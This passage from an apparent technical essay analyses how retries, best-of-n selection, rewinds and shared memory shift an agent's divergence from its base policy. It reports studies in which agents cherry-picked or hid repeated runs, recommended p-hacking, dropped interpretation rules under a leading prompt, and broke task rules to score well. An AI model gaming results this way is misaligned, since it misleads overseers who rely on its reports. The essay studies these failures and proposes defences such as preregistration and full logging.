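The formula doesn't depend on what happens inside each of the n runs, so it covers tool outputs and actions together. Wahi likewise applies it to full trajectories. The formula doesn't depend on the length of a run either. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) uses the looser limit of ln n for sequences of any length in which each token depends on earlier ones.

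The formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although researchers long treated it as exact. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound from data-processing inequalities. The true divergence can be far below the bound when the score is only pass or fail. In the coding example, the best of eight runs diverges from the base policy by 0.73 bits, while the formula gives 1.74. No value of n can raise the divergence above 0.737 bits, because once one run has passed, further passes add nothing. Beirami and colleagues also show that when every run has a different score, the gap between the formula and the true divergence is at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats, where δ is the probability of the most likely run. Any single long agent run is very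 unlikely, so in this case the formula is nearly exact.

Best-of-n also makes no run more than n times as likely as it was under the base policy. If the base policy causes an accident once in a million runs, the run selected from eight has at most an eight in a million chance of containing one. Bounding only the average divergence, at 1.74 bits, would allow accidents in up to 11% of selected runs. The chance of an accident in any of the eight runs is also at most eight in a million, which matters if the discarded runs had real effects.

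The environment determines how the total splits between action terms and environment terms. If the score depends only on which of many plans the agent picks, all 1.74 bits are action terms, and a model trained on the selected runs can reproduce them. All 1.74 bits are environment terms if the agent always does the same thing and the score is noise, so the agent learns nothing from training on the selected runs.

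The gamble falls close to the second case. With n = 8, there is a 57% chance that at least one run contains a winning gamble, in which case best-of-n delivers that run. The delivered run earns 2.14 on average, compared with 0.8 for a single base run. It diverges from the base policy's runs by 1.33 bits, with 0.014 from action terms and 1.32 from environment terms. A model trained on the delivered runs gambles 57% of the time and averages 0.77, less than the base policy. Raising n to 32 increases the average delivered reward to 2.93 and lowers the trained model's average to 0.61.

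This also limits a well-known comparison with KL-constrained training. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that, for long sequences and a suitably large n, best-of-n comes close to the distribution that earns the most reward within a KL limit. For text a model writes alone, training can aim at that distribution. If the sequence includes random tool outputs, the best distribution also makes favourable outputs more common, as an optimistic planner does, so no policy can produce it. The formula also assumes that selection happens between complete, independent runs, so it doesn't directly cover a harness that repeats single tool calls within a run.

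## Repeating tool calls until the answer is favourable

Selection can also happen inside a run, one tool call at a time. Many harnesses automatically retry failed calls, usually for a good reason such as a dropped connection. If a harness also retries calls that worked but returned an unfavourable answer, the log can contain more favourable results than making each call once would produce.

### Hidden and visible repetition

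Suppose an agent runs a test that passes with probability 0.1. The harness reruns the test after each failure, up to 20 draws in total, and writes only the last result to the log. The log then shows a pass with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If the base policy's runs come from an ordinary harness that makes each call once, the environment term for this call is

0.878 × log₂(0.878/0.1) + 0.122 × log₂(0.122/0.9) ≈ 2.75 − 0.35 = 2.40 bits.

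The agent and the base policy both asked for one test, so the action terms are zero. Assuming that the environment terms cancel would then give a divergence of zero.

Now suppose the harness makes each call once, and the agent openly does the same reruns itself. The base policy reruns a failure half the time, with the same limit of 20 calls, so each rerun adds log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit, to the action terms. The expected number of reruns is 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁹, or about 7.8, so the action terms total about 7.8 bits, and the environment term is now zero.

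Both procedures end in a pass 88% of the time. The 2.4 bits are the divergence between one logged result and one ordinary call, while the 7.8 bits are the divergence between whole sequences of decisions. In the second comparison, the base policy also reruns some failures, so it ends with a pass in 18% of its runs. The final results of the agent and the base policy diverge by only 1.7 bits. The other 6.1 bits come from the difference in how many calls they make before stopping.

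| Calls allowed | Final pass rate | Environment term if hidden | Action terms if visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 0.05 bits | 0.9 bits |
| 5 | 41% | 0.47 bits | 3.1 bits |
| 10 | 65% | 1.28 bits | 5.5 bits |
| 20 | 88% | 2.40 bits | 7.8 bits |
| No limit | 100% | 3.32 bits | 9.0 bits |

The visible figure also depends on how often the base policy reruns failures. With 20 calls allowed, it falls to 1.2 bits if the base policy reruns 90% of failures and rises to 52 bits if it reruns 1%. The hidden figure depends only on the test and the number of draws, and it stays below the best-of-n limit, which is 2.95 bits for 20 draws.

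The environment term cancels if the base policy's runs go through the same retrying harness, but the log is still inaccurate. A test that passes one time in ten appears to pass nearly nine times in ten, whichever agent wrote the patch.

An agent can also put the loop inside a single command, such as a script that runs the test until it passes and prints only the last result, so a reader of the log can see the command but not the failed runs. If the base policy would write such a script one time in four, the script adds 2 bits to the action terms, however many times the test runs. The environment term is zero, as it was for the hospital's timetable solver.

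Even a harness that retries only technical failures can bias the log. Suppose 10% of test runs pass, half of the failing runs time out, and none of the passing runs do. If the harness retries after every timeout until it gets a result, about 18% of the logged results will be passes.

### Seeds and search results

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, so the same seed normally reproduces the same random choices. If results follow a bell curve, the best of ten seeds is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, even if the method being tested doesn't improve results.

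When the agent writes the seed into its command, picking the seed is an action. If the base policy would pick any of 1,024 seeds with equal probability, always using the same one adds 10 bits to the action terms, whether or not that seed gives a favourable result. If the harness picks the seed and the log omits it, any selection shows up in the environment term instead.

*A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (2026) reports what was probably a lucky draw. Agents searched for the best configuration of a neural network that solves a physics equation, and the researchers then retrained two of the chosen configurations ten times each. One configuration's error in the original search was lower than in any of its ten retrainings, while the other's was close to its retraining average. This is only modest evidence of luck, because even without any selection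 the original result would be the lowest of the eleven one time in eleven. Across the retrainings, both configurations still reduced error more than a hundredfold on average compared with the baseline, so most of the improvement was real.

Selection accounted for more of the gain in InnovationEval, in which the research group Epoch AI asks agents to find a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they haven't seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best efforts achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained without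 the selection that went beyond the task's rules.

Merely choosing which run to report can create an apparent improvement. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) uses 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of software bugs. With the settings unchanged, an agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was counted. Many papers report gains of 2 or 3 points from a single run per task.

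Selecting among search results has a similar effect. Suppose a search returns ten pages, one of which supports some claim. The base policy cites a page at random, and the agent always cites the supporting one, which adds log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, to the action terms. If a helper program reads the ten pages and passes only the supporting one to the agent, the agent has no choice to make, and the 3.3 bits move to the environment term, measured against a helper that passes on a random page. The visible and hidden figures match because the selection is a single choice and not a series of reruns.

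### Evidence from AI agents

P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes p-hacking by an agent that helps Meta staff analyse A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on randomly assigned groups of users. In "a number of sessions", the agent recommended techniques such as removing readings from unfavourable days. Some users sought this kind of help, for example by asking whether any seven-day period was statistically significant, and occasionally succeeded. The paper doesn't report how common the behaviour was.

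The bias in the agent's reports came from the choice of what to calculate, not from the arithmetic, which was all done by deterministic code. Suppose a change to a product has no effect, and an agent checks five metrics in each of four separate weeks. If the 20 checks are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance that at least one looks significant. An analyst might once have needed hours for this search, but an agent can make each comparison in seconds. The full log would list all 20 requests, but a manager who saw only the significant week would have no reason to doubt the result.

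The wording of a request can affect what an agent leaves out. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), a blog post about the coding agent Codex, describes a study in which a prompt that favoured one conclusion raised the share of verdicts supporting it from 10% to 90%. The agent kept the same statistical analysis but left out the rule for interpreting the results. This second-hand account deserves less weight than the studies with published designs.

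Selection can also be built into the software that runs an agent. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning research from idea to paper. Each system picks the most promising of several experiments to develop or report. Researchers are supposed to make this choice without looking at the test data, which they save for a final check. Luo and colleagues reversed the test scores within sets of five experiments, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score.

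Over 200 trials, Agent Laboratory picked this experiment 10% of the time, compared with 1% before the reversal. The AI Scientist v2 picked it 49% of the time, compared with zero. Neither system trained on the test data, and Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse of metrics. But a system that picks experiments by their test scores will tend to report ones that scored well by chance, even without deliberate misuse by its language model.

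Agents also mistake lucky results for progress. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined logs of agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model. Of the results the agents read as improvements, only 16% truly beat the best result so far, but later experiments built on 91%. In a chip-design task, the figures were 29% and 52%.

Not every study has found cherry-picking. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers read the raw model calls and all the code, and found no significant reward hacking, which they defined as hiding or misrepresenting experiments to support a more compelling conclusion. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results.

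The original researchers still rejected both of the agents' papers, and one thought the results came from "post hoc choices". The agents had also abandoned promising ideas after small, weak tests. An agent can therefore report its experiments honestly and still draw its conclusions from noise. Two case studies are too few to show how often agents cherry-pick, but they are evidence that agents don't always do so when they have the chance.

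### Committing in advance

One protection is to decide what to run, and what will count as success, before seeing any results. Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time windows, exclusions made after the fact, and experiments that users extended after seeing the results. Under its rules, teams may look anywhere when debugging, but they should base product launch decisions on the metrics, success criteria and duration they fixed beforehand.

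Preregistration makes such a plan public. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template that covers random seeds, retry limits and the number of prompts tried during development. These choices are easy to vary and often go unreported in the published paper. To show how much they can matter, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Depending on the version, a researcher could conclude that language models show strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

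A plan gives less protection if the researcher has already tried the experiment on the same model. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest preregistering the experiment and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect, using 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, it failed to do so on the next in 73.9% of cases on one task and 72.7% on the other. In their preregistered test, six of seven false effects disappeared.

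Some of those effects were probably due to chance. In the second task, a combination counted as producing a false effect if the model gave the desired answer for at least 53% of 100 pairs of food diaries, and random guessing would reach that threshold about 31% of the time. Rerunning the experiment on any model would expose many such cases. The method also misses about a quarter of false effects, and the researcher has to wait for a new model.

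Fixing seeds in advance also limits the search. In the 153 runs in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, agents built on 18 models tried to train a small language model in fewer steps. To claim a record, an agent had to train with eight fixed seeds, and the log kept all eight results. The average had to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would clear about once in 1,000 attempts. Prime Intellect added these constraints because agents in earlier runs had abused the number of samples to pass the statistical test.

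Even with the constraints, an agent that claimed 50 records for useless changes would have about a 5% chance of getting at least one accepted by luck, if the attempts were independent. In 42 of about 100 runs, agents also discovered that the same seed could give slightly different results, because the graphics processors aren't deterministic. For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three runs and continued the best one after 24 hours, which favours models whose results vary a lot.

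A stricter protocol in *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) freezes the final candidate, trains it again from scratch, and keeps the final test environments sealed until then. It also counts failed seeds in the result. Fresh tests like this can remove much of an apparent gain. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), three modified coding agents led their first comparisons. On new tasks, their gains were −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10 percentage points, and none passed the test for a confirmed improvement.

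### Logging every draw

If the log includes every call and every result, anyone can see the repetition and calculate how much it contributes. Most logs are incomplete. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) observes that a typical pipeline does not record the comparisons an agent discarded.

Luo and colleagues measured how much fuller records help an AI reviewer find papers that reported only the most favourable test results. Given only the paper, the reviewer caught 32% of these and wrongly flagged 25% of the sound papers. Given the logs and code as well, it caught 67% and wrongly flagged 27%. Even with the fuller records, if one paper in ten had the fault, nearly four out of five flagged papers would be sound.

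A number can appear in an agent's log and still be reported unfairly. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numerical claims in papers written by agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agents' files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The researchers wrote a program that traces each number to its proper source, and human reviewers agreed with 78 of the 85 claims it certified. But if an agent did 20 runs and reported only the best, the program would certify that result too, because it does come from the run that the paper names.

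Some draws never reach the developer's log. An outside service may retry a request internally and return only the final answer. If the harness that repeats the calls also writes the log, it can leave the repeats out, so a separate program should keep the log.

Reviewers can also find from the logs that an agent won by breaking the rules, which no statistical correction for luck would fix. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that the highest-scoring runs of coding agents were disproportionately likely to break the rules, and recommends auditing runs before ranking them.

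### Charging for the number of draws

Another approach is to allow repetition but require stronger evidence. The n-fold limit for best-of-n also applies here, so requiring an extra log₂ n bits of evidence covers every way of selecting one of n draws. For 20 draws, this is 4.3 bits, more than the 2.4 bits in the test example because it must also cover results much rarer than a one-in-ten pass.

The Bonferroni correction in statistics applies the same idea by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. For the 20 checks of a product change, the threshold falls from 5% to 0.25%, and the chance of at least one false positive falls from 64% to 4.9%.

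The correction for repeated draws has to cover every draw the rules allow, not only those the agent makes before it stops. Suppose the agent stops at the first significant result, and the significance threshold for the kth check is 5%/k. If the rules allow 20 independent checks, the chance of a false positive is 17%.

Penalising the agent for the number of draws works only if somebody counts them correctly, and it can be too harsh. For example, overlapping seven-day windows share most of their data, so 20 of them are less likely to produce a favourable result by chance than 20 independent tests. A developer could instead subtract an amount from the agent's reward for each call. In the test example, a rerun passes with probability 0.1, so subtracting more than a tenth of the reward for a pass means that a rerun lowers the agent's expected reward. This would also discourage reruns that the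 agent needs to work out whether a test is flaky.

### Comparing logged answers with known frequencies

Hidden repetition changes how often each answer appears, and an auditor who knows the true frequencies can look for the change. Suppose the auditor suspects that each logged result comes from 20 hidden draws of the test that passes one time in ten. Each logged pass is log₂(0.878/0.1), or 3.1 bits, of evidence for the suspicion, and each logged failure is 2.9 bits against it. If the suspicion is correct, the evidence for it averages 2.4 bits per run, the same as the environment term. A likelihood ratio of 100 to 1 requires 6.6 bits, which takes about three runs. With only two hidden draws, it would take about 126 runs to reach the same ratio.

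These bits add up only if the runs are independent. They may not be, because many tests may fail together when the machine is overloaded or pass together when it is quiet.

An auditor who doesn't know the true pass rate can't distinguish a harness that hides failures from a test that really passes 88% of the time. Calling the tool outside the harness gives an approximate reference rate. If the auditor knows only that the true rate is at most 20%, a logged pass rate of 88% still gives at least 1.5 bits of evidence per run against every rate in that range. But if the harness secretly draws twice and logs a pass when either draw passes, a true rate of 10% is logged as 19%, which is within the range, so no number of runs would expose the repeated draws.

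True frequencies also drift as people update services, machines and code. Suppose an update raises the test's pass rate from 10% to 15%, but the auditor still uses the old figure. Each honest run then gives, on average, 0.018 bits of evidence against the old rate. After 1,000 runs the total is about 18 bits, or odds of roughly 200,000 to 1. The old rate is wrong, but nobody has repeated any calls. Making direct calls among the logged ones, at the same times and on the same machines, helps to separate drift from repetition, because drift affects both sets of calls.

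Frequency tests are weakest when the harness repeats calls only in the runs that matter most. If it repeats them in only 1% of runs, for example those that decide whether to release a product, the overall pass rate rises from 10% to 10.8%, and an auditor needs about 14,000 runs to get evidence of 100 to 1. An auditor who examined the release decisions separately would need only about three runs.

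## Resets, rewinds and memory carried between attempts

A harness can repeat a single tool call, restart a whole task, or return the agent to an earlier point and let it try again with a note about what went wrong. The final log may then show one smooth run, although the agent needed several attempts.

### How agents go back

A restart returns everything to the original state. A snapshot is a saved copy of the agent's files, and sometimes of its running programs, that the harness can restore. A replay starts from a fresh environment and repeats recorded actions to get back to an earlier point. When the agent continues from an earlier state, the steps that originally followed it become a discarded branch.

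Researchers built the systems described here to improve performance or to study how well agents recover, not to study divergence. Their implications for measuring divergence are inferred from how they work.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves a snapshot of the agent's context and files before each call to the model. An agent that gets stuck picks an earlier snapshot and writes a note about the failed attempt. The software restores the context and files, then adds the notes from all attempts so far. It copies earlier replies and tool results from the log instead of running the calls again.

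On 82 engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 solved 62.2% if it carried on after each failure, 78.0% if it restarted from scratch with a record of earlier failures, and 87.8% if it could rewind with notes. It solved 51.2% when it rewound without notes, and 43.9% when rewinding restored the context but not the files. After every submission, a checker described the first unmet requirement on a hidden list, so each failure gave the agent useful information. The runs had no token limit, so the comparison doesn't control for computation.

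In *Travel Back to Move Forward* (2026), Ye, Shi and colleagues train a small model to decide when to rewind and what to write in the note. The reward for a note is the progress made after the rewind minus the progress made in the abandoned branch. In Minesweeper, the model won 58.8% of games without rewinding, 63.5% with rewinding, and 95.3% when it could also continue after hitting a mine, with up to three attempts. The last figure fell to 69.7% when the model received the raw record of the abandoned branch instead of a note. A model trained with a standard method did slightly worse on all four test tasks when it could rewind.

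Remembering a failure doesn't always help. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) told agents in *LongPuzzleBench* that their puzzle could no longer be solved. The agents restarted, but most of them made the puzzle unsolvable again, whether or not they remembered the first failure.

In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. They pushed an agent off course, let it try to restore an earlier state, and then replayed the rest of the original actions to see whether the task still succeeded. The strongest open-source agent recovered on its own in fewer than 1% of cases. Explicit recovery instructions raised the success rate by an average of about 18 percentage points across agents.

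The effect on complete tasks was small. One model's success rate rose from 39.4% to between 40.2% and 44.3%, depending on how much of the history it saw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 1.5 points, while two agents that were worse at recovering lost 1.5 and 3.3 points. Most of these changes are no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, varied who decides to reset in ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules the player has to work out. The agent issued the reset command itself in one version, while in the other a short script issued it whenever the game was over, following a convention already in the agent's instructions. The score combines the number of levels completed with how few actions they took.

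| Model and reasoning effort | Score, agent resets | Score, script resets | Cost, agent resets | Cost, script resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 34.9% | 45.9% | 14.2 | 42.2 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 52.4% | 61.4% | 20.2 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, extra high | 77.3% | 84.6% | 16.6 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, maximum | 91.0% | 93.3% | 18.0 | 18.9 |

Token counts are weighted and given in millions. With GPT-5.5, the script more than doubled the token count, so extra computation may explain part of the gain. A reset is an action with a probability under the model only if the agent issues it, and this is the important change for measurement.

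### Discarded branches

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds 5% of the time. The harness allows up to ten attempts, stops at the first success, and keeps only the last attempt. The success rate rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

If the agent is simply the base model, both policies give the same probability to every action in the kept run. The summed log-ratios are exactly zero. But the kept runs succeed eight times as often as single runs of the base model, so they diverge from those runs by

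0.401 × log₂(0.401/0.05) + 0.599 × log₂(0.599/0.95) ≈ 1.21 − 0.40 = 0.81 bits.

As with best-of-n, the bits from selecting among attempts count toward the environment term if chance determines which attempts succeed, and toward the action term if the agent's choices do. The log-ratios are zero in both cases because the model's probabilities cover only its choices within an attempt, while the harness selects which attempts to keep.

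In one of Zhuang and colleagues' tasks, the agent ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote six test files that it was supposed to preserve. After rewinding and discarding that branch, it used the right setting and met all ten requirements. The restored context no longer included the damaging command, only a note about it.

Restarting runs after technical faults can also bias results towards success. Rodionov points out that a struggling agent often runs for longer, so it is more likely to be running when a service fails. Suppose half of all runs succeed, successful runs take 2 hours, failed ones take 20, and each hour has a 1% chance of an interruption. Repeating every interrupted run until it finishes raises the success rate from 50% to about 55%. To avoid this, Rodionov discards and repeats the whole set of tasks, including those already finished. *Handling Errors*, a guide to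 the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, also warns that retries can shift the distribution of results. The software records the errors that led to each retry.

### Choosing the restored state

Now suppose a run of the base policy can succeed only if it first reaches a promising state. One run in eight reaches it, and 40% of those succeed, which again makes 5% overall. A harness that saves a snapshot of that state and starts every new run there succeeds 40% of the time on the first attempt.

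If the log begins at the snapshot, the starting distributions differ by log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The action terms are still zero because the agent hasn't changed. If the log includes the steps that led to the snapshot, the 3 bits come from those steps. Starting the base policy from the same snapshot removes the difference, but it then also succeeds 40% of the time. A developer who wants to limit an event has to use its probability when starting from the snapshot, rather than its probability in ordinary runs.

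Bang and colleagues took tasks that an agent had failed and let it continue from various points in the failed run. The agent did better from every later starting point than from a full restart, and the advantage was largest when it had few attempts.

Resets during training can change the distribution of runs without changing the final policy. In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026) sent a learning agent back to its starting point at random moments. The resets changed which states the agent visited, but not its reward or learning rule. In a simulation of walking past a cliff, the agent learned faster with resets and ended up with the same policy as without them.

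A replay might not restore the intended state. If five of the recorded calls each have a 10% chance of returning something different, a replay reproduces the original results only 59% of the time. The replayed actions also don't respond to the new results, so they no longer show what the policy would do. Bang and colleagues handled this by replaying each successful run several times and keeping it only if every replay succeeded. This is reasonable for testing recovery, but it selects for predictable environments. A sequence of actions that works half the time has only a one in eight chance of succeeding in all of three replays.

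### Notes and the choice of reference

Suppose an agent has to open one of 16 doors. On an earlier attempt it learned that the prize is behind door 11, and it kept a note of this through the rewind, so it now opens door 11 every time. If the base policy isn't given the note, it opens each door equally often, and the agent's divergence from it is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. If the base policy is given the note, it opens door 11 in 98% of runs, and the divergence is only log₂(1/0.98), or 0.03 bits.

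The 4 bits measure how unusual the choice is for an agent that knows nothing about earlier attempts. The 0.03 bits measure how much the agent's use of the note differs from the base policy's. The chain rule requires the second calculation, because the note is part of the history when the agent chooses.

The divergence is harder to locate if the prize moves from task to task and the log omits the notes. Over many tasks, the agent then opens each door equally often, as the base policy does, so their logged choices look the same. But the agent always finds the prize, while the base policy finds it one time in 16. All 4 bits of divergence are now in the environment term, as they were for Ortega and colleagues' expert, who knew where the prize was.

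Scoring the base policy with the note in its context is risky unless the writing of the note is scored too. Suppose a note tells the agent to skip a security check. The base policy would skip the check once in 1,000 runs without the note and nine times in ten with it. An agent that always skips the check diverges by 10 bits from the base policy without the note, but by only 0.15 bits from the base policy with it. If the base policy would write such a note once in 1,000 runs, writing it every time adds 10 bits, bringing the total back to about 10. If the base policy would write it after half of all failures, the total is only about 1 bit. In that case the base policy is unsafe in this harness, and staying close to it offers little protection.

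### Counting every attempt

The repair is to define the trajectory so that it includes everything that happened. Ye and colleagues already write a complete trial in this way:

Γ = (σ₀, ρ₀, e₀, σ₁, ρ₁, e₁, …, σ_M).

Each σ is a stretch of ordinary actions and responses, including any steps the agent later abandons. Each ρ is a decision to rewind to a particular state, and each e is the note the agent carries back. An extended trajectory must also include the harness's decisions, such as when to reset, which attempt to keep, and what to remove from the model's context.

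The harness then counts as part of the policy, and the chain rule gives

D(extended runs) = starting term + model's action terms + harness terms + environment terms.

The model's action terms now include its rewinds and notes. Each harness term compares what the two harnesses would do after the same complete record. The environment responds to a rewind with the restored state.

The example with ten attempts gives different results depending on what is compared:

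| Comparison | Divergence | Base policy's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Summed log-ratios in the kept run | 0 bits | 5% |
| Kept runs against single base runs | 0.81 bits | 5% |
| All attempts, base restarts after half of its failures | 7.0 bits | 9.5% |
| All attempts, both use the same automatic restarts | 0 bits | 40% |

In the third row, each restart adds 1 bit, and the agent restarts 7.0 times on average. The last row is also zero, but unlike the first row, it has the right success rate. The agent and the base policy really are the same in that harness, and both succeed 40% of the time.

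Removing the discarded branches from an extended run leaves the kept run. If the same procedure selects what to keep for both policies, then by the data-processing inequality, any upper bound on the divergence between the policies' extended runs also applies to their kept runs.

Some systems already keep most of the necessary records. Zhuang and colleagues create a new file for each rewind and record in its header the run and step it branched from. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that restores an earlier state but keeps its records of model calls, human decisions and effects on the outside world.

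Under the extended count, the divergence is infinite if one harness always restarts after a failure and the other never does. A developer can avoid this by comparing two models in the same harness, or by choosing a reference harness that sometimes restarts. The count also includes differences that may not matter. For example, AgentRewind can offer up to 80 snapshots, and an agent that always picks a particular one could add 6.3 bits per rewind if the base policy picks at random.

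### Resets by a person

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes a menu that lets the user rewind the code, the conversation, or both. If the user rewinds only the code, the agent still has the failed attempt in its conversation history. Rewinding only the conversation removes that history but leaves the changed files in place, and these can still carry information about the attempt.

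A person outside the system under test is best treated as part of the environment. Their contribution cancels if they would respond to the base policy in the same way after the same history. It doesn't cancel if the base policy ran unsupervised, or if the person was more patient with one agent than with the other. In the ten-attempt example, the 7.0 bits move into the environment term if a person restarts every failed run of the agent but only half of the base policy's.

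People also remember what a rewind deletes. A user who saw the prize behind door 11 can rewind the conversation and type "try door 11". The restored conversation then contains the instruction but not the reason for it. Keeping the abandoned branch in the log preserves the reason, but no log can include everything a user knows.

The record should also include small interventions. Zhuang and colleagues logged four occasions when they stopped a program that was waiting for input, and then reran the affected tasks.

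### Changes that cannot be undone

Rewinding a computer doesn't undo effects outside it, such as a sent email. Zhuang and colleagues' system restores the agent's working files but can't undo network requests or changes to outside services. Claude Code doesn't track files that the agent changes through shell commands, and it usually doesn't restore edits made by helper agents. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that restoring only the files leaves running programs inconsistent with them. Two states can look identical on screen but differ in a hidden settings file, so Bang and colleagues test a restored state by checking what happens next.

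Changes left over from an abandoned attempt have the same effect as a command missing from the log. If the attempt changed a database, later queries return results that nothing in the kept run explains. The extended trajectory includes the change, so the environment's probabilities cancel again if the base policy faces the same environment.

The discarded attempts also matter for safety. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of emailing a confidential file. If the agent makes up to ten attempts per task, and eight on average, it will email the file in about 0.8% of tasks. Someone who checked only the kept attempts would find this in 0.1% of tasks.

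*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that tries to make remote changes reversible. The software records how to undo each change to a database, and a rollback applies these corrections in reverse order. The software refuses requests it can't reverse. This makes rewinds safer, but it also changes the environment, because some requests that used to work now fail. Base policy runs from before the software was installed are therefore no longer a fair reference. A rollback also doesn't rewind the agent's context, so the agent's knowledge of the failed attempt still has to be counted.

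### Several agents with one memory

When agents share a memory, one agent's note becomes another's observation. A developer who measures only the reader's divergence treats the writer as part of the environment. The writer's contribution cancels if the base policy also reads notes from the same writer, but not if the developer has trained both agents.

If an agent always writes "door 11" in a shared file, when its base policy would name each of the 16 doors equally often, it diverges from that policy by 4 bits. Another 100 agents then read the file and all open door 11. Their base policy would follow the note 98% of the time, so each reader adds 0.03 bits, and the total divergence for the whole group is about 7 bits. If the 100 agents all chose door 11 without a shared note, the total would be 400 bits.

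The lower figure is correct, because the base agents would also nearly all follow whatever note they shared. But a change that adds little divergence can then affect many runs at once, and a limit on each reader's own divergence would miss it. The developer has to add up the action terms of every agent, each given what that agent had seen, and estimate the probability of an accident for a whole group of base agents with the same shared memory. If the memory lasts from one task to the next, the trajectory has to cover all of those tasks.

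### Tools that are trained models

A tool may itself be a language model. *AOrchestra* (2026) treats handing a subtask to another agent as a tool call. *E³-Orch* (2026) trains only the model that assigns the work and treats the models that do it as part of the environment. This is consistent as long as those models stay fixed, because their probabilities cancel.

The environment terms stop cancelling if someone retrains a helper. Suppose a coding agent always follows a helper's advice about failing tests. The helper used to recommend editing the test 1% of the time, and after retraining it does so half the time. The agent's action terms are zero, but each piece of advice adds 2.33 bits to the environment term. Counting the helper as part of the policy moves those 2.33 bits into the action terms. Giving the base policy the retrained helper too would reduce the divergence to zero, but the base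 policy would then no longer be the system that the developer trusted.

A sensible rule is to count as policy everything the developer trains, selects or rewrites between the two systems. The line between model and harness is already hard to draw. For example, in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a model writes the harness for each helper, including its goal, context, tools and budget. Those decisions are ordinary model outputs, so a developer can score them like any other action.

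The rule is harder to apply when another company runs the tool. The developer may not know when the company has retrained it or have access to its token probabilities. Sending the same test requests at regular intervals can reveal common changes but not rare ones. If a retrained tool misbehaves once in 10,000 requests, 1,000 test requests have about a 90% chance of missing it.
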